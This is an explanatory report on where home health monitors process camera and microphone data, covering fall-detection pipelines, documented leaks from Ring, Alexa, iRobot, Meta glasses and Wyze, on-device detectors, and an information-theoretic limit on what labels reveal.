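# Privacy of camera and microphone data in ambient AI: local and cloud processing in home health monitoring

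## How home health monitoring uses cameras and microphones

Ambient AI is software that senses a room continuously and acts without anyone addressing it. A smart speaker answers after someone says its wake word, but an ambient system has no wake word and can respond to a thud, a change in somebody's walk or a bed that stays empty. The older name for the field is ambient intelligence, which *Trustworthy intelligent rooms* defines as electronic environments that respond to the presence of people. Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Overhearing LLM Agents*, describe the newer systems built on large language models (LLMs) and note that they may take in a great deal of input over long periods when nobody needs help.

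Home health monitoring systems capture video and sound in rooms such as bedrooms and kitchens, mostly in older people's homes, and their designers have to choose where to analyse the data. Local processing happens on the sensor itself or on another device in the home, often a hub, which is a computer that receives data from several sensors. Cloud processing happens on servers elsewhere, run by the vendor or a company it hires. In *Edge-AI Instrumentation Framework for Multimodal Biometric Sensing in Active Aging Environments*, Guarda, Torres-Guin and colleagues (2026) expect local processing to respond faster and send less sensitive data over the network, but they add that both benefits still need testing in real homes. Small devices also have limited computing power and energy. The main reason to use the cloud is multimodal LLMs, which accept images, video or sound as well as text. The largest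 of these run in data centres, so a vendor that uses one to interpret events in a bedroom has to send some data about them out of the home.

### What the systems look for

Home health monitoring mainly targets falls. About 30% of adults aged 65 and over fall at least once a year, and those falls lead to 800,000 hospitalizations in the United States, according to Axios' *How AI helps prevent falls at Arizona senior living facilities* (2026). The time spent on the floor afterwards also matters. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) cites a study of people over 90 in which about 80% of those who fell were unable, at least once, to get up unaided, and 30% lay on the floor for an hour or more. Call alarms were widely available but went unused in most of the falls. The argument for a wall-mounted sensor is that a pendant alarm works only if the person wears it and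 presses it.

Other systems track slower changes in how fast and how steadily someone walks, when they get up, and how long they sit. These everyday activities are markers of frailty and of whether a person can stay at home safely, and no single type of ambient sensor covers them all, as *Privacy-Preserving Ambient Sensing for Activities of Daily Living* notes. Some of this monitoring needs no camera. Motion detectors and door contacts can track a daily routine. A six-month pilot in Kuala Lumpur will use radar and thermal sensors in up to 50 homes to detect falls and unusual inactivity, according to AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026).

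Microphones can pick up what a camera misses in the dark or around a corner, such as a thud, a bout of coughing or a cry. Home Instead, a home care company that uses an audio monitoring system from the firm Sensi, lists audible falls, calls for help and sounds of pain among the events the system detects. The list also includes remarks about medication, sleep and past hospital visits, low mood, talk of self-harm, and both friendly and tense exchanges between client and caregiver. Recording these exchanges makes the care worker a bystander, someone recorded by a system she did not choose. It is hard to judge from outside how well such products work. Sensi publishes testimonials that its system caught a urinary infection and a medication error, but ACL's *Reimagining home care work with AI*, a US government review, found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of AI tools for home care.

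Home health monitoring now also uses language models to write summaries for relatives and clinicians. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) sent an older woman's son a daily LLM-written account of her day for three months, based on data from sources including her watch and home sensors. The mother kept up with the summaries at a rate of 95.6%, and the son at 90.0%. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes a consumer version already available for ordinary security cameras, a "Home Brief" that gives subscribers an overview each evening of what happened at home.

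### The pilot in Yuma

The best-known trial of cameras for home health monitoring is in Yuma, Arizona, where a Stanford team led by the computational neuroscientist Ehsan Adeli placed very small cameras in the living rooms of eight apartments for older people. The software looks for early signs of cognitive decline. Stanford HAI's *Ambient Intelligence, Human Impact* (2025) lists examples such as watching television for ten hours straight, walking unsteadily, and frowning and hand-waving more often. Adeli wants to show these signs on a dashboard so that a doctor can follow a patient's behaviour over months.

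Stanford University's *Ambient intelligence, human impact* describes the privacy terms of a home health monitoring project. Cameras are allowed only in living rooms and kitchens. Residents can switch them off, or ask staff to, and can decline to hand over footage at any point. The team encrypts stored data and has no live view. It does not blur the video, because blurring would prevent the analysis, so anyone with the decryption key can see faces.

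It is less clear where the analysis runs, because Stanford's articles say only that it happens "on the back end." The best clue is the registration of a study that Adeli leads, Stanford University's *Automatic Assessment of Neuropsychiatric Symptoms at Home*. Participants record one room for 7 to 30 days, then return the camera's memory card in person or in a prepaid FedEx envelope. The registration does not mention Yuma, and another copy of the record, *Assessing Cognitive Decline at Home*, lists Palo Alto as the only site. But the investigator and the symptoms are the same, and a mailed memory card would fit both the lack of a live feed and the right to withhold footage. If Yuma works this way, the video stays in the apartment during recording, and the full video then goes to the researchers for analysis on their computers.

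Such a design suits a disease that develops over years. It cannot help someone who is on the floor now.

Residents of another community, in Prescott Valley, declined to take part. According to Bryan Ziebart, whose company manages the Yuma site, they feared that Stanford would report who had dementia and that those people would end up in memory care permanently. He says his company receives no such information. Encrypting the video would not address the residents' fear, because they were worried about what someone might conclude from it.

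### A fall at 2 a.m.

For example, an 82-year-old woman might live alone, with a daughter in another city and a care worker who visits. She has a camera with a microphone in her bedroom and a hub in the hallway. At 2 a.m. she gets out of bed, loses her balance and falls.

*AI打开养老新世界* ("AI opens a new world of elder care"; 林 and 乐, 2026) describes an emergency in February 2026 at a home in Wuxi, China, that had a radar sensor and no camera. At 1:10 a.m. the sensor detected that the resident had left her bed. A call-centre worker responded within three seconds, saw on the screen that nobody was near the device, and rang the woman three times without an answer. At 1:15 the worker rang the family. A relative went to the home, found that she had slipped in the living room, and reported back at 1:26. An ambulance was called at 1:29.

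It took most of those nineteen minutes to find out what had happened. The radar showed the worker that the bed was empty, but it could not show that the woman was on the floor. A video clip might have shown this much sooner, but it would also have let a stranger see her injured and in her nightclothes.

### From the sensor to the stored record

Between the fall and the daughter's phone the data pass through seven steps. Most of the steps can run in more than one place.

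| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Light, heat and sound in the bedroom | A continuous stream of video and audio | The device in the room |
| Gate | The stream | A signal that something may have happened | Sensor, hub or vendor server |
| Clip | The seconds before and after the signal | A short file of video, sound or both | Sensor, hub or vendor server |
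| Model | The clip, often with a written instruction | A label or a description | Sensor or hub for small models; vendor server; third-party model provider |
| Decision | The model's answer and a set of rules | Alert or no alert | Hub or vendor server |
| Alert | The decision, sometimes with the clip | A spoken question, a call or a message | Hub, vendor server, call centre |
| Stored record | Anything from the steps above | Archives, logs, summaries | Memory card, hub, vendor server, model provider |

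Junca and Junca, who founded a company that develops home monitoring, describe a working prototype that combines a thermal camera with an ordinary microphone. The camera's resolution of 160 × 120 pixels is too coarse to show a face, but the microphone picks up speech clearly. A small processor in the room compresses both streams and sends them continuously to a server.

The next step is the gate, a detector that needs little computing power and runs constantly to select moments for closer analysis. In the prototype, it multiplies a sound score by a movement score, each between 0 and 1. The sound score rises from 0 at 8 decibels above the room's usual background to 1 at 24 decibels above it. The movement score reaches 1 when a tenth of the picture changes. The gate opens when the product is at least 0.15 and the two signals occur within two seconds of each other. If the scores rise linearly,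 a thud 16 decibels above background (0.5) and a change in 3% of the picture (0.3) are just enough to open it. A very large movement can also open the gate by itself, but 98% of openings came from sound and movement together. A slow, quiet collapse in a room that is already busy does not open the gate, so no later step runs.

Recording triggers vary by vendor. Google's cameras capture sound for the description only after they detect motion or a person, animal, package or vehicle. If the 82-year-old woman fell outside such a camera's view, her shouting alone would not start a recording.

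The clip is the short stretch of video or sound that the gate passes on. The prototype's clips normally begin 3 seconds before the trigger and end 15 seconds after it. To include those first 3 seconds, some device must already have been recording before the trigger, even if it only holds the last few moments in memory and then overwrites them.

Junca and Junca convert the clip into an ordinary video file with sound and send it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a multimodal LLM that Google hosts. They instruct the model to report a fall only if it is very certain. It returns where the person ended up, a yes or no on whether they fell, and a sentence of explanation. In this system, the vendor and the model provider are separate companies. Google is both for its own cameras, and it processes the recorded events on its servers. A vendor can also convert speech to text first and give the language model only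 the transcript, not the voice recording. Zhu and Callison-Burch found that earlier systems usually did this.

Software then turns the model's answer into a decision. The prototype rejects a result of "fall" if the person ended up on furniture, since sitting down heavily is not a fall. Software can also wait to see whether the person gets up. In a project covering 26 Beijing households, a ceiling radar first warns the monitoring platform, then calls and texts the emergency contact if the person has not got up within 150 seconds, according to 北京日报's *跌倒报警器“智能守护”独居老人* (2026) ("Fall alarms watch over older people living alone"). Residents asked whether the equipment would record them around the clock, and staff told them that it collects no sound or images. However, the set also includes a voice alarm that reacts to a shouted "help", and such an alarm has to process the sound of the room continuously,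 whether or not it stores any.

The alert may start in the bedroom, where the prototype asks the woman "Are you okay?" through a speaker so she can stop a false alarm before it wakes her daughter. If she does not answer, a system can ring the daughter, a call centre or an ambulance. The designer has to choose whether to send them only a line of text or the clip as well.

The record stored afterwards can be much larger than the alert suggests. The prototype produced 9.8 clips an hour, each 18 seconds long, so the model reviewed about three minutes of every hour while the server archived the full hour. If the server is outside the home, the gate limits what the model receives but not what leaves the bedroom. Junca and Junca did not release their home recordings because they contain private conversations. The stored record also includes derived data, which is anything computed from a recording,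 such as a body outline, a transcript, a summary or the alert itself. Derived data take up little space and are easy to search. A Google subscriber can type "unfamiliar visitor" and get the matching events, or search for a person whose face is in the household's library.

### Who might see the data

For the household in the example, the possible viewers are these:

- The resident herself, though not always. Google restricts its camera descriptions to adult administrators of the home, so a mother whose daughter set up the account may see less of her own day than the daughter does.
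- Her family. The woman in the study by Li and colleagues had agreed to share anything with her son, then grew uneasy about summaries that were accurate and still misleading. One kind described her as mostly sedentary, because the sensors picked up her kitchen better than her walks with the dog.
- Care workers, their agency and clinicians. Many home systems send data to cloud platforms where health professionals can respond to it, as *The “ELDERDES” model* describes. The visiting care worker may receive alerts and also appear in the recordings.
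- The vendor's staff, from the call-centre worker at 2 a.m. to the engineer who later investigates why the system missed a fall.
- Contractors whom the vendor pays to label or check clips. In past cases such workers have listened to recordings from people's homes.
- The model provider, if the vendor rents its language model from another company. The resident may never have heard of this company, which receives the clip and may keep logs of the request.
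- Police and courts, which can demand records from whoever holds them: the resident for a memory card or a hub, a company for a server.
- Intruders, who can go after the camera, the hub, the daughter's account or the vendor's servers. Breaking into one hub exposes one home, whereas a vendor's server may hold the bedrooms of every customer.

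## How recordings made at home have reached other people

The simplest argument for local processing is that it avoids creating copies outside the home that could leak. If the video of the 82-year-old woman's fall never leaves the hub in her hallway, no vendor employee can open it, no contractor can label it and no server fault can send it to another customer. This is almost true by definition, but how much it matters in practice depends on how recordings have actually got out of people's homes. In some of the worst cases, the weak point was a password, which local processing does not strengthen.

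The best-documented cases involve security cameras, a smart speaker, robot vacuums and camera glasses, not products sold for home health monitoring. But these devices captured much the same scenes a home health monitor could, including bedrooms, bathrooms, people undressing and private conversations. One victim was 87 and lived in an assisted living facility.

### Employees who could open any video

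In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Ring, a maker of doorbells and home cameras that Amazon had bought five years earlier. Ring had sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016, and customers routinely put them in bedrooms and bathrooms. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), until September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 it had no technical barrier to staff downloading and sharing them.

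Between June and August 2017, a Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom". Ring's systems did not detect this, but a colleague noticed it. Her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts.

Ring then narrowed access in stages, but the misuse continued. In January 2018 another employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. In May 2018 an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about that customer's videos. Ring had no basic measures for detecting such access before February 2019, so the FTC concluded that the company could not know how often it had happened. The figure of 81 women, which covers one man over three months, is therefore a minimum.

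Local processing would have prevented most of this. An engineer searching a company's servers for bedroom recordings would find none if they were stored on memory cards and hubs in customers' homes. It would have helped less against a former employee who, according to a whistleblower, gave Ring devices to numerous people and then watched their videos without their knowledge. Someone who sets up a camera for another person can often keep a login to it, wherever the video is analyzed. In home care, a son, daughter or agency may set up the camera.

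Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds in a settlement. The FTC also required it to delete the videos and face embeddings it had obtained before 2018, and any work products derived from those videos. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image, sound or text, and Ring could still have used the face embeddings to recognise people if it had deleted only the videos.

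On the same day, the Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, sued Amazon over Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. Alexa starts recording when it detects a wake word, and it saves each request as both audio and text. According to the department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' voice recordings between August 2018 and September 2019. About half of them had no business need for it, and many did not work on Alexa products. The complaint gives no example of an employee misusing this access, so the figure shows only how many people could have listened. None of them would have had access to recordings if the speakers had processed requests locally and sent nothing to Amazon.

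### Workers who label images

Companies also show recordings to people on purpose. A model learns to recognise a chair or a person from examples that someone has labelled by hand, and companies often hire contractors in poorer countries to do the labelling.

In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in pictures taken inside people's homes by test versions of iRobot's Roomba, a robot vacuum with a camera at the front. The workers posted at least 15 of the pictures, including one of a minor and one of a woman on the toilet, in social media groups where they talked about their jobs. MIT Technology Review revealed this in December 2022. Eileen Guo, who investigated the story, told Marketplace that the images went from testers' homes to iRobot's servers and then to service providers such as Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Scale AI had hired the workers.

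iRobot replied that the pictures came from employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer data was involved. Nearly a dozen participants in its data collection then contacted the magazine. In MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), they describe agreements that permitted the use of images for "machine learning and object detection" but never mentioned that other people would look at them. One tester, who works in IT for a bank, had expected people to label the videos and did not mind. What he objected to was that a contractor had been able to export them.

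Local processing would not have prevented the iRobot leak, because the test vacuums were there to collect training data. iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, defended the collection as part of making the company's robots smart. Similarly, a fall detector that runs entirely on a hub can analyse the woman's bedroom without sending anything out, but it had to learn from recordings of people, which probably passed through a developer's servers. Using actors to stage falls would avoid some of this exposure, but a vendor that wants examples of real falls at night has to get them from real bedrooms.

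Labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses raises a different problem, because the footage came from customers. The glasses have a camera and microphones, and the wearer can ask Meta's AI assistant about what is in view. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were reviewing the recordings. The reporters had interviewed more than thirty employees of Sama, an outsourcing company that labelled data for Meta. According to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*, the footage they described included bathroom visits, sex and bank cards. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, mentions a pair of glasses lying on a bedside table that recorded a partner who had never consented. It is unclear how many people the footage shows.

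Meta says it filters the data to protect people's privacy. Former employees told the Swedish reporters that software blurs faces automatically but sometimes misses them, especially in difficult lighting, so blurring may also be unreliable in a dark bedroom. Sama guarded against leaks like the Venezuelan one by putting cameras in the office and banning devices that can record. These measures make it harder for workers to take images away, but the workers can still see them.

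Accounts differ on how much choice the wearers had. Gioino attributes the footage to users who opted in to sharing data for AI training. In September, a Meta spokesperson gave a broader description: "If you use Meta AI, we may review that data" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). Some of the images may also have been taken by accident. The technology site UploadVR explains that the glasses can mistake other speech for "Hey Meta" and take a picture.

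The gate in a fall detector can make the same kind of mistake, and very few of the clips that Junca and Junca's prototype passed on could have been falls. If a vendor has people check such clips, the reviewers will mostly see ordinary activity that set off a sensor.

Two users filed a class action against Meta on 4 March 2026, and on 31 August their lawyers extended it to bystanders whom Meta's smart glasses had recorded. They argue in the amended complaint that a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to have the recording stored and inspected overseas. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. More users sued in September, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026). By then, Meta had ended its contract with Sama, which issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled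 the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* (2026). Regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations.

Sama would have had no footage to review if a model on the glasses or the wearer's phone had answered the questions and Meta had collected nothing for training. Some buyers may have thought the glasses worked this way. The Swedish reporters visited ten eyewear shops, where many of the staff believed that all data stayed locally in the app, but the reporters ran their own tests and found that it did not.

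### A fault that mixed up customers' cameras

On 16 February 2024, as cameras made by Wyze were coming back online after an outage, about 13,000 customers received thumbnails from cameras that were not theirs. Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024) reports that 1,504 of them tapped on a thumbnail. Most taps only enlarged the picture, but some could have played the video. The number of people whose homes appeared in the thumbnails may differ from the number who received them.

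Wyze blamed third-party caching software, which keeps recent data readily available so that a server can respond faster. When the cameras reconnected, the software became overloaded and matched pictures to the wrong accounts. Stronger passwords and better staff vetting would not have helped, because the error required no intruder or dishonest employee, and every customer involved had logged in properly.

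Local processing would have made a clearer difference in this case than in any of the others. A hub that stores only one household's pictures cannot confuse them with another household's. The protection weakens if the hub sends thumbnails through the vendor's servers so that a daughter can view them from another city. The vendor would then again have many families' pictures in one place, if only briefly, unless the hub encrypted them so that only the daughter's phone could open them.

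### Intruders who had the password

The same FTC case against Ring also involved strangers logging in as its customers. They tried passwords stolen from other websites, which works when people reuse them, or used software to guess passwords. Between January 2019 and March 2020, they compromised the accounts of more than 55,000 US customers. In at least 910 of those accounts, the intruders took further actions, such as watching live or stored video. Indoor cameras were a relatively small part of Ring's range but made up about 40% of the roughly 1,250 devices affected in this smaller group, so the intruders seem to have preferred them. In at least 20 cases, they kept their access for more than a month.

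Ring's cameras have a speaker and a microphone so that owners can talk to whoever is in the room. Intruders who gained access to the cameras used them to insult children and threaten families. The FTC lists among the victims an 87-year-old woman in assisted living, whom an intruder sexually propositioned and threatened with violence. A fall detector that plays the question "Are you okay?" also needs a speaker. If its app lets relatives talk through the device, a stranger with a stolen password can talk to the person in the bedroom too.

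Ring had introduced optional two-factor authentication in May 2019, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, in addition to the password. Fewer than 2% of customers used it that year. Moving the analysis into the home would have changed little, because the app showed an intruder whatever it showed the owner, and an app that fetches video from a hub would do the same. Ring could have reduced the damage by making the second factor compulsory, as the FTC later required for customer accounts. Removing remote viewing would have reduced it further, but many families want that feature.

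The largest case by number of cameras was in South Korea, where the National Police Agency announced on 30 November 2025 that four people had been arrested over the hacking of about 120,000 internet-connected cameras and the sale of sexually exploitative videos made from the footage. The headline of The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025) mentions only homes, but Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025) includes businesses, and TechCentral.ie (2025) lists gyms and medical clinics among the targets. The number of private homes must therefore be lower than 120,000, though it is not clear by how much.

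Police do not believe that the four suspects worked together. One had broken into about 63,000 cameras and edited the footage into 545 videos, which sold for virtual assets worth about 35 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold* (2025). A second had broken into around 70,000 cameras and produced 648 videos. Together, these figures exceed the reported total of 120,000 cameras, so the suspects may have broken into some of the same ones. Because there were far fewer videos than hacked cameras, most of the owners probably do not appear in anything the suspects sold, although a stranger still had access to their cameras.

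The suspects got in through weak security settings, including easily guessed passwords. They attacked the cameras themselves, so keeping only one household's data on each hub offers less protection than it may seem to. Someone who can repeat the same break-in tens of thousands of times does not need a central server, and the 63,000 cameras compromised in this case exceed the 55,000 Ring accounts that intruders compromised over more than a year. Local processing would have protected these owners only if each device also had a unique password or no internet connection.

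### Recordings that users thought were gone

Until mid-2019, when Alexa users deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the written transcript. The Department of Justice noted that the play button and the text both disappeared from the user's screen, which suggested that both files were gone. Amazon continued to use the transcripts to improve its products. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and the government's case against Amazon was largely about their data. Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty, according to the FTC.

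The company had similar trouble with location data from the Alexa app. In February 2018 it discovered that deletion requests were not reaching every place where it stored the data. It recorded the fault as corrected that October, but found in April 2019 that the fault was still there. More deletion errors kept turning up until early 2022. Even a large company can evidently lose track of its own copies, and a monitoring vendor that sends clips to a model provider has to arrange for deletion there as well.

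A popular compromise is for a device at home to turn speech into text and send only the text to the cloud. That would have prevented Amazon employees from listening to children's voices, but Amazon could still have kept the transcripts that it in fact failed to delete.

In 2026, investigators looking into the disappearance of Nancy Guthrie recovered Nest doorbell footage from Google's systems, even though the user had believed it was not kept. Such leftover copies can help people searching for a missing person, but the case also shows that a user's belief about what a company keeps is a poor guide to what investigators can obtain from it. If the footage had never left the doorbell, there would have been nothing to recover from Google, and an intruder who took the device would have taken the evidence too. A family that worries more about a burglar or an abusive carer than about the vendor's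 staff could reasonably want a copy stored elsewhere.

### Where the place of processing matters

In every case but the South Korean one, a company held a readable copy of the recordings outside the home. That copy could reach the wrong person without malice. Ring's engineer deliberately looked for videos of bedrooms, but Sama's workers were doing their jobs and Wyze's customers were checking their own cameras. Encrypting stored videos does not keep out an intruder who has a customer's password, because the service decrypts them for anyone who logs in as the owner. Ring was encrypting its stored videos by late 2019, and intruders were still getting in this way.

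Weak or reused passwords led to the two cases with the most confirmed break-ins, Ring's customer accounts and the South Korean cameras. In such cases, the security of the login matters much more than where recordings are processed. Keeping recordings at home protects against insiders at the vendor, such as engineers, provided the vendor has no remote access to the hub for repairs. It does not protect against a relative who set up the account or a care worker who knows the password.

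For the woman with the hub in her hallway, the likeliest way in may therefore be the app on her daughter's phone.

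## How local processing reduces what leaves the home

If the hallway hub deletes each picture a fraction of a second after analysing it, an intruder with the daughter's password finds only a line of text such as "fall, bedroom, 2:04 a.m." The protection local processing gives the woman therefore depends on what the hub keeps and passes on, as well as on its location.

### From picture to label

A camera delivers video as a series of still pictures called frames. In a local system that deletes its pictures, every frame goes through the same steps:

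1. The camera writes the frame into the device's working memory. A colour frame of 640 × 480 pixels takes up 921,600 bytes, because each pixel needs one byte each for red, green and blue.
2. A model reads the frame and computes something much smaller from it. This may be a body pose, meaning the positions of a person's joints, or a label such as "person on floor".
3. The program frees the memory, and later data overwrite the frame.
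4. The program passes on only the pose or the label, which may go to another model, an alert or a log.

The protection fails if the program writes the frame to a disk or sends it over the network before the third step. Freeing memory does not erase it immediately, but a camera that runs at several frames a second soon reuses the space. If frames stay only in working memory, a burglar who steals the device gets no recording, because that memory empties when the power goes off.

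A system that deletes its frames can alert a daughter that her mother fell, but it cannot show her the fall. The vendor's engineers also cannot review the footage of a false alarm to find out what caused it. Junca and Junca's prototype keeps its clips, so a person can check what happened.

### A fall detector that discards the colour picture

*Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (Ramesh, Rathika and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs on the AMD Kria K26, a small computer module with a chip that engineers can configure for particular neural networks. Its camera simultaneously captures a colour frame and a depth frame, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour.

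The first model detects people in the colour frame and draws a box around each of them, and the program then discards that frame. A second model uses the part of the depth frame inside each box to estimate the positions of 15 joints in three dimensions, which gives 45 numbers per person. A third model uses these positions over a series of frames to classify the person as falling or not.

The detector processes about 2.5 frames a second when the models run one after another and up to 4.5 when two of them run in parallel, while the camera can supply 60. Much of the delay comes from aligning the depth frame with the colour frame, which takes roughly a tenth of a second. One test recording of 175 frames lasted just under six seconds, but the slower version took 43.65 seconds to process it.

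The team stored the models' numbers with 8 bits each instead of 32 so the models would fit on the module. Accuracy fell from 74.45% to 74.00% for the person finder, from 93% to 84.13% for the joint estimates, and from 96.91% to 75.85% for the fall classifier.

A program that always answered "no fall" would match that last figure, because 1,423 of the 1,876 frames in the validation set (75.85%) showed no fall. The match may be a coincidence, but it means that the reported accuracy is no evidence that the compressed classifier can recognise a fall. The more encouraging result, 401 of 453 fall frames detected with six false alarms, matches the accuracy of the uncompressed model.

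The person finder also missed people when detection mattered most. It found nobody in 50 of the 175 frames in the test recording. Ramesh and colleagues report that many of these frames came from the end of the video, where the person was falling or in an awkward posture. The model was trained on pictures of crowds, which presumably show few people lying on the floor.

The Kria detector shows that a small device can discard the colour picture early and still continue the analysis. It does not yet show that such a device would detect the woman's fall at 2 a.m. The detector also keeps some derived data, regularly writing the time and its latest predictions to a log file.

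### A monitor that writes its own alerts

A second system adds a language model without using the cloud. In *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring*, Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues (2026) combined a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with a Hailo-8L chip that speeds up neural networks. The detection model recognises people and 79 kinds of object. It takes about 65 milliseconds per frame with the Hailo chip and about two seconds without it.

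Once the model has listed the people and objects it detects in a frame, the program releases the frame from memory. It then compares the list with the previous one and reports an event only if something has changed, such as a person entering or leaving, the number of people changing, or an object appearing or disappearing. It ignores repeats of the same event for five seconds to avoid excessive alerts when detection is inconsistent from frame to frame.

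Phi-3 Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, runs on the same board and receives the event as a short text. The text contains the time, event type, object name and a brief description, but not the object's position in the picture. The model turns this into one or two sentences for a human operator, and only those sentences may leave the device.

Writing the event descriptions takes about 43 seconds. The camera keeps working in the meantime, but the program queues at most two events and silently drops any others. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for a log that someone reads later, and recommend fixed sentences for alerts that must arrive within a second. Fall alerts are in this category. Using fixed sentences would sacrifice little, because in the published examples the model mostly rewords its input, turning "1 person(s) entered the frame" into "One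 individual has entered the monitored area." The model also occasionally adds plausible details that the input does not support, and the operator cannot check them because the frame is gone.

This system was built for general security monitoring and has no label for a fall. If the woman collapsed in full view of the camera, the person count would stay at one and the system would generate no event. If the detector stopped recognizing her on the floor, as the Kria's did, the monitor might report an empty room. The team measured speed and memory use but not how often the detector was right.

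### The same steps for sound

A local audio system holds a short stretch of sound in memory, runs a model on it, passes on the result and overwrites the sound. Smart speakers have long detected wake words this way. A small model on the speaker compares the latest moments of sound with one phrase and discards them if they do not match. A home health monitor has no such phrase, so its model has to label whatever sound the microphone picks up.

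A very cheap chip can label sounds. *Real-Time Acoustic Scene Recognition for Elderly Daily Routines Using Edge-Based Deep Learning* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a microcontroller with 128 kilobytes of working memory, worn on a lanyard. The device turns about one second of sound into a grid of 30 pitch bands by 32 time steps, then assigns the grid one of 17 labels. The model needs 5.15 kilobytes of working memory and 2.4 milliseconds per decision, and was 98.5% accurate.

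But the 17 labels are places such as a bus, a café, a library and a home. In the example, the correct label would be "home" before the fall, during it and while the woman lay on the floor. To detect the fall, the model would have to learn from recordings of thuds and cries, and the 98.5% figure would not apply to that harder task.

Some consumer products already label particular sounds. According to Apple, its newest watches can recognise sirens, alarms and doorbells without sending sound to a server. The sound goes into a part of the chip that the operating system and apps cannot read, and the chip deletes it after processing. This is a stronger barrier than the Raspberry Pi offers, where deletion depends on an ordinary program working as intended.

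Local speech recognition protects privacy less, because a transcript preserves most of what matters in a conversation. Apple plans a test release in late 2026 of two features that handle the transcript differently. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work*, one of them, Live Rewind, holds recent sound in the protected buffer, where new sound continuously replaces the old. When the wearer double-presses a button, the watch displays the last 15 seconds of speech as text. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

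Siri Recap takes notes on conversations throughout the day. A small model checks whether anyone nearby is speaking, much like the gate in a fall detector. The watch sends the encrypted sound to the wearer's phone, which transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. The phone sends the condensed text to Apple's servers, where a larger model writes the summary. Apple says condensing removes filler words and signs of tone but keeps the topics.

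In home health monitoring, the topics of conversation are often sensitive in themselves. "I stopped taking the blue pills, you know, because they were making me so dizzy" might be summarized as "stopped medication, dizziness", which is much shorter but just as sensitive. Apple says it designs its summaries to omit some sensitive information. Its examples include financial data and government identity numbers, but not health information.

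### What a label can reveal at most

Information theory sets a limit on what a label can give away. Let S be a secret, such as whether the woman had a visitor, let X be the recording, and let Y be the message that a program computes from the recording. The entropy H(S) measures in bits how uncertain an outsider is about the secret. One bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The mutual information between the secret and the recording is

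I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S | X),

where H(S | X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the outsider has seen the recording. The data processing inequality states that

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X).

In words, a message computed from a recording reveals no more about the secret than the recording does. The proof is short. The information that X and Y provide together can be split up in two ways:

I(S;X,Y) = I(S;X) + I(S;Y | X) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X | Y).

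Because the program computed Y from X alone, someone who already has the recording learns nothing more about the secret from the message, so I(S;Y | X) = 0. This leaves

I(S;X) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X | Y),

and the last term cannot be negative. That term is the information about the secret that the recording would have added to the message, and it is what an outsider loses when the hub deletes the recording.

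The inequality also applies to anything computed later from the message. A cloud model that receives only "person entered" cannot recover the visitor's face, even if it writes a detailed description of the visit.

However, the two sides of the inequality can be equal. If the secret is whether the woman fell, a perfect fall detector's label reveals as much about it as the video would, by design. Sending only the label protects other secrets in the same recording, such as what she was wearing or whose photograph stands by the bed.

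A message that can take n values carries at most log₂ n bits, so the number of possible messages sets another limit on how much information leaves the home. If the hub reports once a minute whether the woman is in bed, up, in the bathroom or out, each report has four possible values and carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The table compares a day of these reports with a day of video and with a day of the intermediate joint positions that the Kria detector computes.

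| What leaves the home | Calculation | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|
| Video at 2 Mbit/s | 2,000,000 bits × 86,400 seconds | 21.6 GB |
| 15 joints, 4.5 times a second | 45 numbers × 32 bits × 4.5 × 86,400 seconds | about 70 MB |
| One of four states every minute | 2 bits × 1,440 minutes | 2,880 bits (360 bytes) |

The video is 60 million times as large as the reports. The joint positions are much smaller than the video but almost 200,000 times as large as the reports. A vendor that promises to send "no images" could send either joint positions or labels, and it matters a great deal which it sends. It could also send embeddings without breaking that promise, and researchers can sometimes reconstruct part of the original from them.

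A small amount of data can still be very revealing. The woman does not change state every minute. If she does so 20 times in a day, the full sequence carries at most

log₂(4 × C(1439, 20) × 3²⁰) ≈ 182 bits.

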